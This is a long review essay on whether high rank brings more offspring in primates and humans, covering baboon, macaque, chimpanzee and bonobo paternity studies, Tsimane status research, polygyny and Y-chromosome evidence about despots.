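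In *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, Huang, Arlet and colleagues analyzed 153 data points from 27 species. Rank was no more strongly related to mating, feeding, fertility or infant survival in species where dominant animals won more consistently. An animal can evidently win nearly all its contests without getting a correspondingly large share of what matters for reproduction.

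### Females who refuse the top male

High rank may not be enough to secure matings, partly because females have their own preferences. *My studies of primates* (Takahata, 2023) describes a group of more than 200 Japanese macaques that Yukio Takahata studied in the 1970s at Arashiyama in Kyoto, in a park where visitors fed them. High-ranking males often courted females and broke up the matings of lower-ranking males, much as the priority-of-access model would suggest. But the females often rejected the highest-ranking males, and most of the pairs they interrupted soon resumed mating. High-ranking males took part in only 15% of the matings when a female was likely to conceive. Takahata and his colleagues later compared several groups fed by people over 12 mating seasons and found a significant correlation between male rank and mating success in only one case.

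Long friendships may have been part of the reason. Some unrelated males and females stayed close together and groomed each other for years but avoided mating. A female's daughters sometimes formed the same kind of friendship with her male companion. A male who stayed in the group for a long time could therefore form many such friendships, which left him fewer females to mate with.

Takahata had no DNA tests, so he had to infer paternity from matings. Crowding may also have made it easier for females to get away from the top males. Alberts and colleagues suggest that mating in secret works better in dense populations, like those in captivity, than on the open ground of Amboseli.

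Female choice also matters among golden snub-nosed monkeys in the mountain forests of central China. They live in units of one leader male and several females, and the units travel together as a band. Bachelor males follow the band and try to take over units. *Beyond the Alpha* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15-year study of one wild band, which the researchers provided with some food. They used genetic data to identify the fathers of 120 infants, and found that the leader of the mother's unit had not fathered 62% of them. Females initiate mating in this species, so they were probably choosing to mate outside their units.

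Status did matter to these males. Males who were leading a unit at the time of conception fathered about 70% of infants. Higher-ranking leaders also fathered more infants within their own units, which contained more females. But rank did not help a male father infants in other units in a given year, and over the whole study the time he spent as a leader mattered more than his rank. Four of the 40 leaders fathered about half of all the infants, and ten fathered none.

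Males can also keep their rank after it has stopped bringing them offspring. *Age negatively impacts reproduction in high-ranking male rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago* (Milich, Ruiz-Lambides and colleagues, 2020) reports on 21 high-ranking males on an island off Puerto Rico during the 2013 mating season. Two alphas, aged 18 and 21, had already fathered 52 and 47 offspring, more than any other male in the study. Both still spent many days with females, and the 18-year-old mated more than any other male. Yet he fathered only one infant that season and the 21-year-old fathered none, while two alphas aged 10 and 11 fathered six and eight. Counting matings alone would therefore have overstated the older alphas' reproductive success. Staff feed these monkeys, which may be why males this old could keep their rank.

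### What high rank costs

*Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins* notes that contests for rank can end in expulsion from the group, serious injury or death. Winning also has less visible drawbacks. In *Life at the Top*, Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues (2011) measured glucocorticoids in droppings from 125 adult male baboons at Amboseli over nine years. The body releases these hormones under stress, and they can weaken the immune system if their levels stay high for long. Higher-ranking males generally had lower levels, but alphas had much higher levels than second-ranking males and about the same levels as males ranked ninth to fourteenth. Males who had held both of the top two ranks at different times had higher levels when they were alpha.

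The reason may be that alphas had 17% more hostile encounters than second-ranking males and spent 29% more time guarding females, which is tiring and makes it harder to eat. Guarding is also how alphas father infants, so they could hardly do less of it without fathering far fewer. Greater insecurity doesn't seem to be the reason, because other males challenged alphas and second-ranking males about equally often, and females groomed both about equally.

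Second place therefore looks fairly attractive. Since alphas father 60% more offspring than second-ranked males, eight months as alpha produce about as many offspring as thirteen months in second place. If staying second let a male remain near the top for more than thirteen months, he would do better not to challenge the alpha. Neither study measured whether second-ranked males stay near the top that long, but selection might well have favoured males who wanted high rank over those who always wanted the highest.

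High rank also seems to make male baboons age faster. *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons* (Anderson, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) estimated the ages of Amboseli baboons from chemical marks on the DNA in 277 blood samples. These marks change fairly regularly with age, and people whose marks make them look older than they are tend to have shorter lives (Ryan and Kuzawa, 2021, *The temporary cost of dominance*). Alpha baboons looked about 11 months older than their true age, a gap equal to 11.5% of a male's expected adult lifespan. One male rose from rank 18 to alpha in less than ten months, while his estimated age rose by 2.6 years. Two males who had dropped far in rank appeared to have become younger.

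An alpha that looks 11 months older will not necessarily die 11 months sooner. Nobody knows whether the marks help to cause ageing or only accompany it, and a harsh early life, which shortens female baboons' lives, had no detectable effect on the marks. There is weak evidence that high-ranking males at Amboseli die at a higher rate. Anderson and colleagues still expect males that can withstand the strain of high rank and hold on to it to have more offspring over their lives. The strain probably reduces the advantage of rank without cancelling it, but measuring the effect precisely would require following many males from birth to death, which is hard because they keep moving between groups.

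### Why this is not yet evidence of a motive

High-ranking primates, especially males, tend to have more offspring. But this doesn't show that primates want rank, or that those who want it most get it.

A young female baboon usually joins the hierarchy just below her mother, and the order can stay the same for generations. If high-ranking females raise more infants, it is mostly because their mothers ranked high. A stronger desire for rank would do little for a female born at the bottom, so selection would favour it only weakly.

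Male baboons win their rank through strength and fighting ability, so selection could have given them bigger muscles and longer canine teeth without changing what they want. Male rhesus macaques typically rise by staying in a group for a long time, so patience may help them more than ambition. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* describes research on Assamese macaques in which males with stronger social bonds formed more coalitions, then rose in rank and eventually fathered more offspring. Selection in that species may have favoured males who were good at forming bonds.

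Observers calculate dominance ranks by recording who wins each contest and placing winners above losers. Wu and colleagues ranked leader males this way, using contests that usually started over a piece of food. A strong monkey who cared only about food, and not about rank, would win most of these contests and still rank near the top.

Shivani and colleagues suggest that selection may have favoured females who find the place in the hierarchy that suits their strength and their chances of finding allies, rather than females who compete for high rank. A weak female who kept challenging stronger ones would mostly get hurt. This disposition would make some animals pushy and others meek, and high-ranking animals could still have the most offspring.

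Studies of personality come a little closer to measuring the desire for power. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* found that male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania with more dominant personalities fathered more offspring, even after accounting for rank. Their personality therefore seems to have helped them in some way other than by raising their rank. But a dominant personality could be mostly boldness or a short temper rather than a desire for power.

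Better evidence would come from animals that fight for rank even when it brings them little else. Takahata saw something like this among female monkeys at Arashiyama. In one family, eldest daughters displaced their mothers in three successive generations. One female, Mi-6369, bit her mother, Mi-63, who submitted, but within half an hour Mi-6369 was badly injured and had lost her new position. In early 1979, she and her own daughter attacked Mi-63 again and seriously wounded her. The park's director later found Mi-63's body in a pool. Yet in about thirty years of birth records from Arashiyama, a female's rank had no apparent effect on her reproduction. Takahata thinks these fights reflect intense competition for the top position, but calls the conclusion tentative because his observations were fragmentary. The monkeys may also have been fighting over the best places at the feeding ground.

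## Must power be won by fighting? Chimpanzees, bonobos and female power

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, and both are equally related to us. Both species live in communities of several males and females, which split into temporary parties to travel and feed. Males usually stay for life in the community where they were born, while females leave around adolescence. But every adult male chimpanzee in the wild outranks every adult female, whereas female bonobos often outrank males. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues report in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* that male chimpanzees coerce females into mating and sometimes kill other chimpanzees. Male bonobos use less sexual coercion, and nobody has reported a killing by them. Despite these differences in male violence, paternity tests suggest that high rank does not bring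 more offspring to male chimpanzees than to male bonobos.

### Chimpanzee fathers

In *Male dominance rank and reproductive success in chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii*, Wroblewski, Murray and colleagues (2009) identified the fathers of 34 infants born over 22 years at Gombe in Tanzania. Alphas accounted for 30% of conceptions, compared with the 37% predicted by the priority-of-access model. Higher-ranking males generally fathered more infants, but the correlation across twelve rank positions was 0.54, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few positions. Males ranked fifth or lower fathered at least as many infants as the model predicted.

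Some low-ranking males fathered offspring by leading a female away from the others for several days. Such pairs often travel to the edge of the community's range, where neighbouring chimpanzees may attack them. Up to 19% of the conceptions happened this way. Low-ranking males also tended to have offspring with younger mothers, whom high-ranking males find less attractive.

At Gombe, as among the baboons of Amboseli, a male's rank at one time is a poor guide to his whole career. Five males fathered infants while they were alpha. They accounted for 23 of the 33 conceptions (one produced twins), but 13 of those 23 happened when they held another rank. FR, the most successful male, was alpha for only three of his seven conceptions. Something besides being alpha must have helped these males father infants, perhaps good health or the preferences of females, and it may also have helped them become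 alpha. Being alpha could also be dangerous. GB was badly wounded in the testicles in a fight at the end of his time as alpha, and fathered no more infants.

Male chimpanzees seldom hold power alone. Newton-Fisher, Emery Thompson and colleagues (2010) describe in *Paternity and Social Rank in Wild Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* how two or three males sometimes guard a female together and share the matings. Males may also tolerate each other's matings in return for support in fights. An alpha who shares matings with his allies fathers fewer offspring now to keep a position that may bring him more later. In their own study of 21 infants in the Budongo Forest in Uganda, alphas fathered more than their share, but middle- and low-ranking males had offspring too. Fathers spent more time with the mother than other males did, though they were not always the ones who mated with her most often.

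### Bonobo fathers

Researchers expected male rank to matter less among bonobos than among chimpanzees because female bonobos' genital swellings, which signal sexual receptivity, last longer. Several females are therefore often receptive at once, and one male can't guard them all.

*Male reproductive skew is higher in bonobos than chimpanzees* (Surbeck, Langergraber and colleagues, 2017) compared the paternity of 13 infants from one bonobo community, at LuiKotale in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with that of 191 infants from five chimpanzee communities. Over seven years, the most successful male bonobo fathered 62% of the infants, while the most successful male chimpanzees averaged 26% over periods of the same length. An index of reproductive skew, which is 0 when paternity is spread at random and 1 when a single male fathers every infant, was 0.22 for the bonobos and averaged 0.03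 for the chimpanzees.

Much of this gap reflects the number of rivals. The bonobo community had about seven males at each conception. The chimpanzee community at Ngogo in Uganda had about 42, and its most successful male fathered 11% of infants. The closest match to the bonobos is a chimpanzee community at Taï in Ivory Coast, which had about six males and a top share of 51%. Surbeck and colleagues adjusted for the number of males and still found more skew in the bonobos than expected in chimpanzees. But the bonobo figure of 62% represents only eight of 13 infants. If one of those eight had had a different father, the share would have been 54%, which is within the range at Taï. Over a longer period of twelve years, the top bonobo's share was 39%, against an average of 20% for chimpanzees.

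Results from Wamba, another site in the same country, support the same conclusion. *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba* (Ishizuka, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2018) covers 17 infants from two groups. Alpha males fathered nine of the 11 infants for whom the researchers knew both the males' ranks and all the possible fathers. Alphas fathered at least nine of all 17, four of whom had no identified father. In one group, the alpha NB fathered six of the seven infants whose fathers could be identified. The seventh infant's mother was also NB's mother.

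In later data, which include a third bonobo site, the most successful male fathered an average of 69% of offspring in bonobos and 44% in chimpanzees. But chimpanzee communities vary so much that the two species overlap. The safest conclusion is that high rank helps male bonobos have offspring at least as much as it helps male chimpanzees.

### Mothers and sons

Toda and Furuichi (2026), in *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*, followed NB's group for five months in 2022 and 2023 and recorded 268 matings. High-ranking males did not mate more often than low-ranking ones, but they had a larger share of the matings with females who were probably fertile. While following individual females, the observers saw 15 such matings, and the five highest-ranking males took part in 13 of them. The same five took part in only 21 of the 51 matings with other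 females.

By then NB had fallen to fourth place. His brother KT was alpha and another brother, KY, was second. Their mother, Ki, was the highest-ranking female. Between 36% and 55% of each brother's matings were with females who were probably fertile, compared with an average of 20% for all males. Ki sided with her sons against other bonobos four times, once stopping a rival from mating. She also intervened in six of KT's 27 attacks on KY. Two males without mothers in the group mated only once between them with a probably fertile female.

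Surbeck, Boesch and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern beyond this one family. *Males with a mother living in their group have higher paternity success* analysed 39 bonobo paternities from four groups and 263 chimpanzee paternities from seven. A male bonobo was about three times as likely to father an infant if his mother lived in the group. Chimpanzee mothers brought their sons no such advantage. Adult male bonobos are also more likely than adult male chimpanzees to have their mothers in the group. *Co–Residence between Males and Their Mothers and Grandmothers Is More Frequent* suggests, based on records of captive animals, that this is because female bonobos survive longer than female chimpanzees.

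Thirty-nine paternities are a small sample for estimating the size of such an effect, and they probably include many of the infants from the earlier studies. Mothers may also pass on qualities that would have made their sons successful even without their mothers present. Still, a mother's presence could plausibly help. Ishizuka and colleagues suggest that males hesitate to attack an alpha because his mother, who can often defeat males, might attack them in return.

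If so, a male bonobo could rise by staying close to a powerful mother, without much ambition of his own, and she could gain grandchildren from her rank. Selection might then favour a wish for power in females partly because their power helps their sons reproduce.

### Why less violence can go with more inequality

In their 2017 comparison, Surbeck and colleagues suggest that violence may spread paternity more widely among male chimpanzees because low-ranking males can use it too. A low-ranking chimpanzee who coerces a female may father an infant that a low-ranking bonobo would not. They also point out that male chimpanzees sometimes kill infants in their own community, so a female may protect hers by mating with many males, which leaves them all unsure who the father is. Female bonobos don't seem to face this danger, so they can choose high-ranking males when they are likely to conceive.

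Bonobo parties also contain a larger share of the community, which makes it harder for a low-ranking male to slip away with a female. Toda and Furuichi add that male bonobos rarely form alliances with each other, so an alpha has no allies to reward with matings. Even KT and KY were hostile to each other more often than any other pair in the group.

These explanations fit the facts, but researchers proposed them only after seeing the surprising paternity results, and they don't yet know how much each one contributes. Male bonobos are aggressive too. Toda and Furuichi recorded 138 aggressive interactions between males in five months. Some kinds of male aggression may be about as common in bonobos as in chimpanzees, so the clearest difference is how severe the violence gets.

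### Females who outrank males

Male bonobos are larger than females, yet *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. The records came from six wild communities and covered 30 years of observation in total. In one community, females won only 18% of these conflicts in one year, and in another they won all of them. Where the researchers could calculate a full hierarchy, a female held the top rank in 47% of the yearly records. Every community also had a male at the top at some point, so bonobo society is not simply ruled by females.

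The researchers tested three explanations for why females had more power in some communities and years than in others. The proportion of males in the community made no difference, and neither did the number of females sexually receptive at the same time, but females won more conflicts where they more often formed coalitions to attack others. Of these coalitions, 85% targeted males. These figures come from a smaller set of 15 yearly records in five communities, and the strength of the evidence depended on the statistical model. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since females who already dominate males may be bolder about attacking them together.

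Female bonobos usually join a community of strangers, so their coalitions are mostly made up of unrelated animals. Their attacks can cause severe injuries, although only two of 57 coalitions against males in two communities may have injured a male. Males sometimes stay away from the others for weeks after an attack. Female power therefore still depends partly on force, but a female can use that force only if others will join her.

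Female chimpanzees can do something similar when conditions allow. Bryer, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees*, observed 17 males and 28 females at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Staff feed these animals, and the females are on birth control, so they have few infants to look after. On average, 22.9% of a female's attacks involved a coalition, compared with 6.5% of a male's. Nine females outranked at least one male, which doesn't happen in the wild, but only the lowest-ranking males were outranked. Females gave males the grunt with which chimpanzees acknowledge a superior 467 times, and no male gave it to a female. Most of these chimpanzees were orphans from the wild, so genetic change can't explain why the females had more power. They probably had more because food was easier to get and they had little childcare to do.

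Bonobos look less exceptional beside other primates. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, collected studies of 121 species. For 151 populations, they knew how often each sex won contests against the other:

| Who won more than 90% of contests between the sexes? | Populations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 25 | 17% |
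| Females | 20 | 13% |
| Neither sex | 106 | 70% |

Near-total male dominance is evidently rare, but the 90% threshold makes primates look more equal than they are, because a population in which males win 85% of contests counts as one where neither sex dominates. In species that live in groups, females won only 18% of contests on average. Strict male dominance is also concentrated among the great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the primates most closely related to us.

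Females tended to win more often in species that live in trees, form pairs or have males and females of similar size. Huchard and colleagues think this is because females in these species have more control over mating. A male who can't force a female to mate has to stay on good terms with her, which gives her leverage. Like prestige, leverage can work without threats. But females were no more dominant in species where they formed coalitions, so bonobo females may be unusual in gaining power that way.

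### A male drive, or a violent one?

Bonobos make it hard to defend the role of violence in some accounts of human ambition, which say that men inherited it from violent male apes. High rank brings male bonobos many offspring, but a male's mother, and possibly the choices of other females, help determine who benefits. A general liking for high rank could be useful to both chimpanzees and bonobos if they learned which methods worked in their own community. A fixed urge to attack rivals would be less useful to a bonobo, because his rivals' mothers may be dangerous. Alternatively, neither species may have a general liking for rank, and selection may have favoured alliances in chimpanzees and attachment to mothers in bonobos.

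Selection for wanting high rank was probably stronger in males, because rank can add far more to a male's number of offspring. NB fathered six infants in little more than three years, whereas a female bonobo usually gives birth once every four to six years. But males and females share most of their genes, so a desire that spread because it helped fathers could also appear in their daughters. Females may benefit from power directly as well, through food, protection from coercion and help for their sons. Surbeck and colleagues (2025) say these benefits remain poorly understood.

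### What the common ancestor may have been like

Female bonobos hold high rank in a way that females of the other great apes don't. The simplest explanation is that this arose in the bonobo line after it split from the chimpanzee line. If so, the ancestor that both share with us was probably more like chimpanzees in this respect. This inference is weak. Huchard and colleagues note that primate lineages have seldom switched between strict male and strict female dominance, which limits formal attempts to reconstruct ancestral behavior.

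A trait that chimpanzees and bonobos share may still have evolved after their ancestors split from the human line. Humans, gorillas and orangutans have subtle signs of ovulation or none, so Toda and Furuichi think the conspicuous sexual swellings of chimpanzees and bonobos probably evolved after that split. The link between male rank and number of offspring is probably older, because it also appears in gorilla groups with several males and in many monkeys. High-ranking males among our distant ancestors therefore probably had more offspring than other males, but paternity tests on living apes can't show how those ancestral males won their rank.

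Huchard and colleagues suggest that power between the sexes was at most moderately unequal among our ancestors, since men are only moderately larger than women and human societies are unusually flexible. But male chimpanzees are also only moderately larger than females, and in the wild males dominate all females.

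## Do powerful people have more children?

In societies without modern contraception, men of higher status tend to have more children, but the tendency is weak. Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies and found an average correlation of 0.19. The true average could plausibly be as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.31 (the 95% interval).

Suppose the men in a village have five surviving children on average, with a standard deviation of three. If the correlation between status and number of surviving children is 0.19, men whose status is one standard deviation above average, higher than that of about five men in six, would have on average 0.57 more children than the average man. Status would account for less than 4% of the variation in how many surviving children men have.

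### What counts as status

These studies measure status by political influence (for instance, whether a man is headman or how his neighbours rank his say in decisions), physical formidability (such as height, strength or a record as a warrior), hunting skill and wealth. Only political influence comes close to measuring social power. The other three are indirect measures. In UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*, von Rueden himself points out that a good hunter or a wealthy man doesn't necessarily have status.

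Using a stand-in for power, such as height, can make power look less important than it is. If height has a correlation of 0.5 with power, and tall men have more children only because they are more powerful, then a correlation of 0.19 between height and children implies one of 0.38 between power and children. But a stand-in can also make power look more important than it is. Gurven and von Rueden report in *Hunting, Social Status and Biological Fitness* that researchers have linked hunters' status to reproductive success almost everywhere they have looked. Some of those hunters' children may have survived because they ate well, regardless of their father's status.

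Height may be a particularly poor stand-in for power. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* (Lidborg et al.) combined 96 studies of masculine traits. Taller men did better on measures of mating, such as number of partners, but only strength and muscularity consistently predicted both mating and reproduction.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi's averaged estimates are almost identical for all four measures of status, at 0.303 or 0.304 for surviving children in polygynous societies. This similarity mostly reflects their method, so it isn't strong evidence that political influence brings as many children as hunting skill does. They averaged many statistical models and counted the difference between types of status as zero in any model that left type out. Those models got nearly all the weight. The type of status therefore didn't help to predict the results, but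 the four effects could still differ. When Zeng and colleagues re-analysed part of the same data, the association with surviving children was 0.18 for formidability and 0.30 for hunting ability. Both intervals are wide, so it remains uncertain whether prestige brings more children than dominance.

### Where status matters most

Status had about as large an effect among foragers (0.18) as among people who garden with simple tools (0.17) and farmers who use ploughs (0.18). The estimate for herders was higher, at 0.29, but it comes from only 15 results. Even with 64 results, the interval for foragers runs from 0.05 to 0.32, so this analysis can't rule out that status matters a good deal less among foragers than among farmers.

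Even among societies that get their food in the same way, powerful people have more children in some but not in others. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, whereas Waorani warriors did not, although both peoples are gardeners with similar politics. In a rural community in nineteenth-century Sweden, landowners had more surviving children. In Finland at about the same time, wealth was more evenly spread and made little difference to how many children survived.

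The marriage system explained more of the variation. The table gives the average effect of men's status in societies with and without polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women. Positive numbers mean that status helped.

| Outcome for the man | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (such as number of wives or age at marriage) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
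| Survival of his children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "Wife quality" (such as her youth, health or productivity) | 0.00 | 0.15 |

A high-status man in a polygynous society can take more than one wife. Where he can have only one, he tends to marry a woman who is healthier, works more productively or has children in quicker succession. In both kinds of society, status is much more strongly associated with how many children a man has than with whether they survive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that the traits behind male status evolved mainly because they helped men mate, and less because they helped them as fathers. They add that many children die of causes no parent can prevent, which would hide some of the benefit of having a high-status father.

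Their average may be slightly too low because the researchers entered a result as zero when a paper reported only that it was not significant and they couldn't get the details. They also found no significant sign that journals had favoured positive results. However, *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes many studies in which wealth or status made no difference to fertility or was linked to fewer children, especially among people involved in a market economy.

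### Is the effect weaker than in other primates?

Von Rueden and Jaeggi also report an effect of 0.80 for males of other primate species, about four times the human figure. Their abstract presents this as a correlation, but their results give it as Fisher's Zr, a rescaled correlation that is easier to average. The conversion is:

r = (e^(2Zr) − 1) / (e^(2Zr) + 1)

Zr and the correlation are nearly the same for small values, so the human figure stays at 0.19. But a Zr of 0.80 is a correlation of only 0.66, and its interval of 0.43 to 1.19 becomes 0.41 to 0.83.

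The two figures also measure different things. The primate figure comes from a single dataset of 53 results and covers only mating success, while the human figure mixes five outcomes. It is fairer to compare the primate figure of 0.66 with the human figures for mating success, 0.20 and 0.13, and the gap is still large.

Some of the gap probably comes from how researchers measure rank and reproduction. Primatologists record which animals give way to others, whereas anthropologists often have to use a man's height or how many cattle he owns. Many primate studies also cover only a short period, which exaggerates the differences between males, as at Amboseli. Counting matings can also overstate the number of offspring, as on Cayo Santiago. The correlation between rank and offspring over whole primate lifetimes would probably be lower than 0.66, though nobody knows by how much.

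There are also good reasons to expect a real difference between humans and other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that men depend more on each other for food than other male primates do, and that weaker men can join forces against a strong one. Women may also have more freedom to choose their partners than many other female primates do. Even where parents arrange marriages, a woman may secretly choose a different father for her child.

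### The bully and the statesman

An average over 33 societies can't show how status leads to children. In *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011) studied this among the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and grow crops in lowland Bolivia. Most Tsimane marriages are monogamous, and women have nine children on average. Von Rueden described the question as who has more surviving children, "the aggressive bully or the charming Statesman". The researchers measured men's dominance by how likely they were to win a one-on-one fight, and their prestige by their influence in the community.

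Influential men and good fighters both had more children within marriage than other men of their age, but only the influential men's children were less likely to die. Both groups also had more affairs, more support from allies and more deference from competitors, but other people did not give them more food or goods.

The strongest link between influence and surviving children was the age at which a man's wife had her first child. Influential men married women who had started earlier, but good fighters did not. In a population with little birth control, starting earlier can mean having more children. A woman who gives birth every 2.5 years and stops at 41 will have ten children if she starts at 17, but nine if she starts at 19.5.

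According to this study, a Tsimane man can benefit from status with only one wife. Von Rueden's dissertation, *The acquisition of social status by males in small-scale human societies*, also attributes influential men's additional children to young wives and the support of allies. It suggests that men seek status partly for their families' sake and not only to attract more women. The figures for children within marriage leave out any from affairs, so they may understate the benefit to high-status men. They could also overstate it if other men fathered some of the children whom high-status men counted as their own.

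The Tsimane men's influence counts as social power because their neighbours listen to them and often do as they suggest, though the men cannot force anyone to obey. If ancestral leaders were like these men, selection may have favoured men who enjoyed being listened to at least as much as men who enjoyed giving orders.

### Influential women

The Tsimane study covered only men because, as von Rueden explained, Tsimane women tend to be shy around unrelated men, and he was a thirty-year-old man asking the questions. In general, less is known about status and reproduction in women than in men, and Zeng and colleagues describe the results for women as more variable.

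In *Mother's social status is associated with child health in a horticulturalist population*, Alami, von Rueden and colleagues (2020) later studied 47 mothers and 47 fathers in one Tsimane village. They showed twelve neighbours photographs of the villagers and asked, among other things, who had the most influence in community debates. Doctors had weighed, measured and examined the couples' 142 children over several years.

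Influential women did not have more children than other women of the same age, but their children were healthier. In a model that adjusted for income, schooling, the parents' size and several other things, the children of a mother at the 75th percentile of influence had a 40% chance of a common illness at a medical visit, compared with 64% for those of a mother at the 25th percentile. Children of more influential mothers were also taller and heavier for their age. The father's influence made no clear difference once the model included the mother's.

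At one village meeting about a new well, a highly influential woman insisted on joining the committee and helped decide where to put it. A woman like her may be able to get clean water closer to home. Influential women also had more say in their households, according to the husbands surveyed. They might use that influence to spend more of the family's money on food and medicine.

Healthier children are more likely to survive, but Alami and colleagues did not measure survival, and 47 mothers is a small sample. The result still suggests that selection could have favoured a wish for influence in women, though for different reasons than in men. A man can have more children by marrying an additional or younger wife, whereas a woman can't easily have many more than nine but may be able to keep more of them alive.

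In some societies women have little status to compete for. *Status does not predict stress* describes the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, as having no differences in wealth or leadership among women. Hadza men with good reputations as hunters do have more children, but their wives are no better nourished than other women, probably because everyone shares the meat.

### Which came first, the status or the children?

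If a Tsimane man married at 20 and became influential at 40, his influence can't have won him his young wife. Perhaps people already saw promise in him at 20. Or his wife and children may have helped make him influential, since a man with many children eventually has grown sons and sons-in-law to support him at meetings. In the village that Alami and colleagues studied, fathers with more children for their age had higher status, which fits either explanation.

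Alami and colleagues looked for reverse causation among the mothers, since a woman whose children are often ill might miss meetings and lose influence. They checked attendance at two meetings and found that mothers of sick children had not been absent more often. Two meetings is a small sample, but few studies of status and reproduction make even this limited check.

The same doubt affects a finding about the BaYaka, foragers in the Congo Basin. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that men with more than one wife have more living children for their age and receive more gifts in an experimental game. Popular men may find it easier to take a second wife, but the extra gifts may also come from the second wife's family.

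High status and having more children may also share a cause. Older men have had more time to gain status and have children, but von Rueden and Jaeggi found that adjusting for age did not change their overall result. Health is harder to rule out. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that high-status Tsimane men have less respiratory illness and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Good health could have helped them gain status and have children, though high status may also have kept them healthy.

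Having many relatives may also explain why some men have both power and many children. *Matrilineal Fertility Inheritance Detected in Hunter–Gatherer Populations* cites research on the Yanomamö, among whom men arrange marriages by exchanging female relatives. A man from a large lineage has many sisters, daughters and nieces to offer, so he can find wives for his sons. He also has many male relatives to back him in a quarrel.

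This uncertainty matters more to the case for an inherited power drive than the exact size of the correlation, because a shared cause such as health could produce the correlation even if ambition made no difference. An eight-year study of Tsimane men, described in Max Planck Society's *Cooperation with high status individuals may increase one's own status*, suggests that men gain status by working with high-status partners. So allies are probably a cause of status as well as a benefit of it.

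### Sultans and khans

The most famous examples of powerful men with many children are despots such as Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727. He reputedly had hundreds of children, far more than any Tsimane headman. The anthropologist Laura Betzig has collected evidence on such despots. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite her work for the view that the reproductive benefits of status peaked in premodern states and empires, where rulers controlled access to large numbers of women.

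One despot has little effect on a whole population. Imagine an empire of a million men who have two surviving children each, except for a sultan who has 500 and whose ambition is three standard deviations above average. He has 250 times the usual number of children, so he adds 3 × 249 / 1,000,000, or about 0.0007, to the selection differential. In the earlier example, a modest link between status and children among ordinary men gave a differential of 0.040, more than fifty times as much. A court of a hundred equally ambitious nobles with 50 children each would add about 0.007, which is no longer negligible. But empires have existed for only about the last five thousand years, and many sons of nobles owed their position to birth rather than ambition.

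Genetic evidence initially suggested that the effect was much larger among rulers. A man passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so geneticists can use it to trace male lines of descent. In 2003 geneticists reported that about 8% of men across a large part of Asia, or some 16 million, carried closely related Y chromosomes. They estimated that the lineage began in Mongolia about a thousand years ago and attributed its spread to Genghis Khan and his male relatives.

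Nobody has found Genghis Khan's remains, so the attribution of the lineage to him rests on its estimated age and on where its carriers live. A later analysis of more complete Y-chromosome sequences dated the lineage to about 2,600 years ago and traced it to ordinary Mongols. If that is right, Genghis Khan did not found the lineage, though he may have carried it.

Even if he did found the lineage, he need not have had an enormous number of sons. For one man to have 16 million male-line descendants after 30 generations, the men in his line must have averaged about 1.7 surviving sons each. If the lineage took 90 generations to grow to that size, the average falls to 1.2. Khans' sons and grandsons inherited wealth and armies, and a moderate advantage that lasts for centuries can produce a huge lineage. But such an advantage is unusual. Von Rueden and Jaeggi, citing another genetic study, say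 that the male lines of high-status men have not consistently outgrown others.

In an earlier and much wider change, the variety of Y chromosomes fell sharply in many parts of the world between about seven and five thousand years ago, after farming spread. Mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, shows no such fall. By one estimate, it was as if only one man had reproduced for every 17 women. Von Rueden and Jaeggi describe this as evidence of a large increase in male reproductive skew. If they are right, farming let a few men accumulate land and herds and father most of the children.

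Other researchers have proposed an explanation based on clans that doesn't require such men. For example, there might be ten clans of 100 men each, with membership passing from father to son, so that all the men in a clan have the same type of Y chromosome. If one clan destroys the other nine and grows to 1,000 men, nine of the ten types disappear, even if every man in the winning clan had the same number of sons. Mitochondrial DNA keeps its variety if the women of the defeated clans survive, or if women had always married into other clans. In a version without killing, clans split along family lines, some branches happen to grow faster, and the smaller ones eventually die out.

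The fall in variety is weak evidence that selection favoured a desire for power, because it has more than one possible explanation. If a few chiefs fathered most of the children, selection could have strongly favoured men who wanted to be chief. But if whole clans grew or died out, a man's prospects depended mainly on the clan he was born into, and loyalty may have helped him more than wanting to rule.

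### Unequal, but not by the standards of mammals

Lineages reflect reproductive success over many generations, but selection in any one generation depends on how unequally its members reproduce. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) compared records on 80,223 people in 90 societies with data on 49 other mammal species.

On average, men had less reproductive skew than males of other mammals, and less than males of the 12 other primates in the sample. Women had about as much as other female mammals. Humans were still within the mammalian range, so men are not uniquely egalitarian. Even in societies where polygyny was common, men had substantially less skew than males of polygynous mammals.

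One reason is that few men have several wives. More than 80% of human societies allow polygyny, but only about 14% of married men among foragers practise it. Ross and colleagues think this is partly because children need their fathers' help. A male who contributes only his genes can give them to any number of offspring, but a herder with ten cows and two wives has only five cows for each family, so he may have far fewer than twice as many surviving children as he would with one wife. Women also have less reason to marry a man who has to divide his herd.

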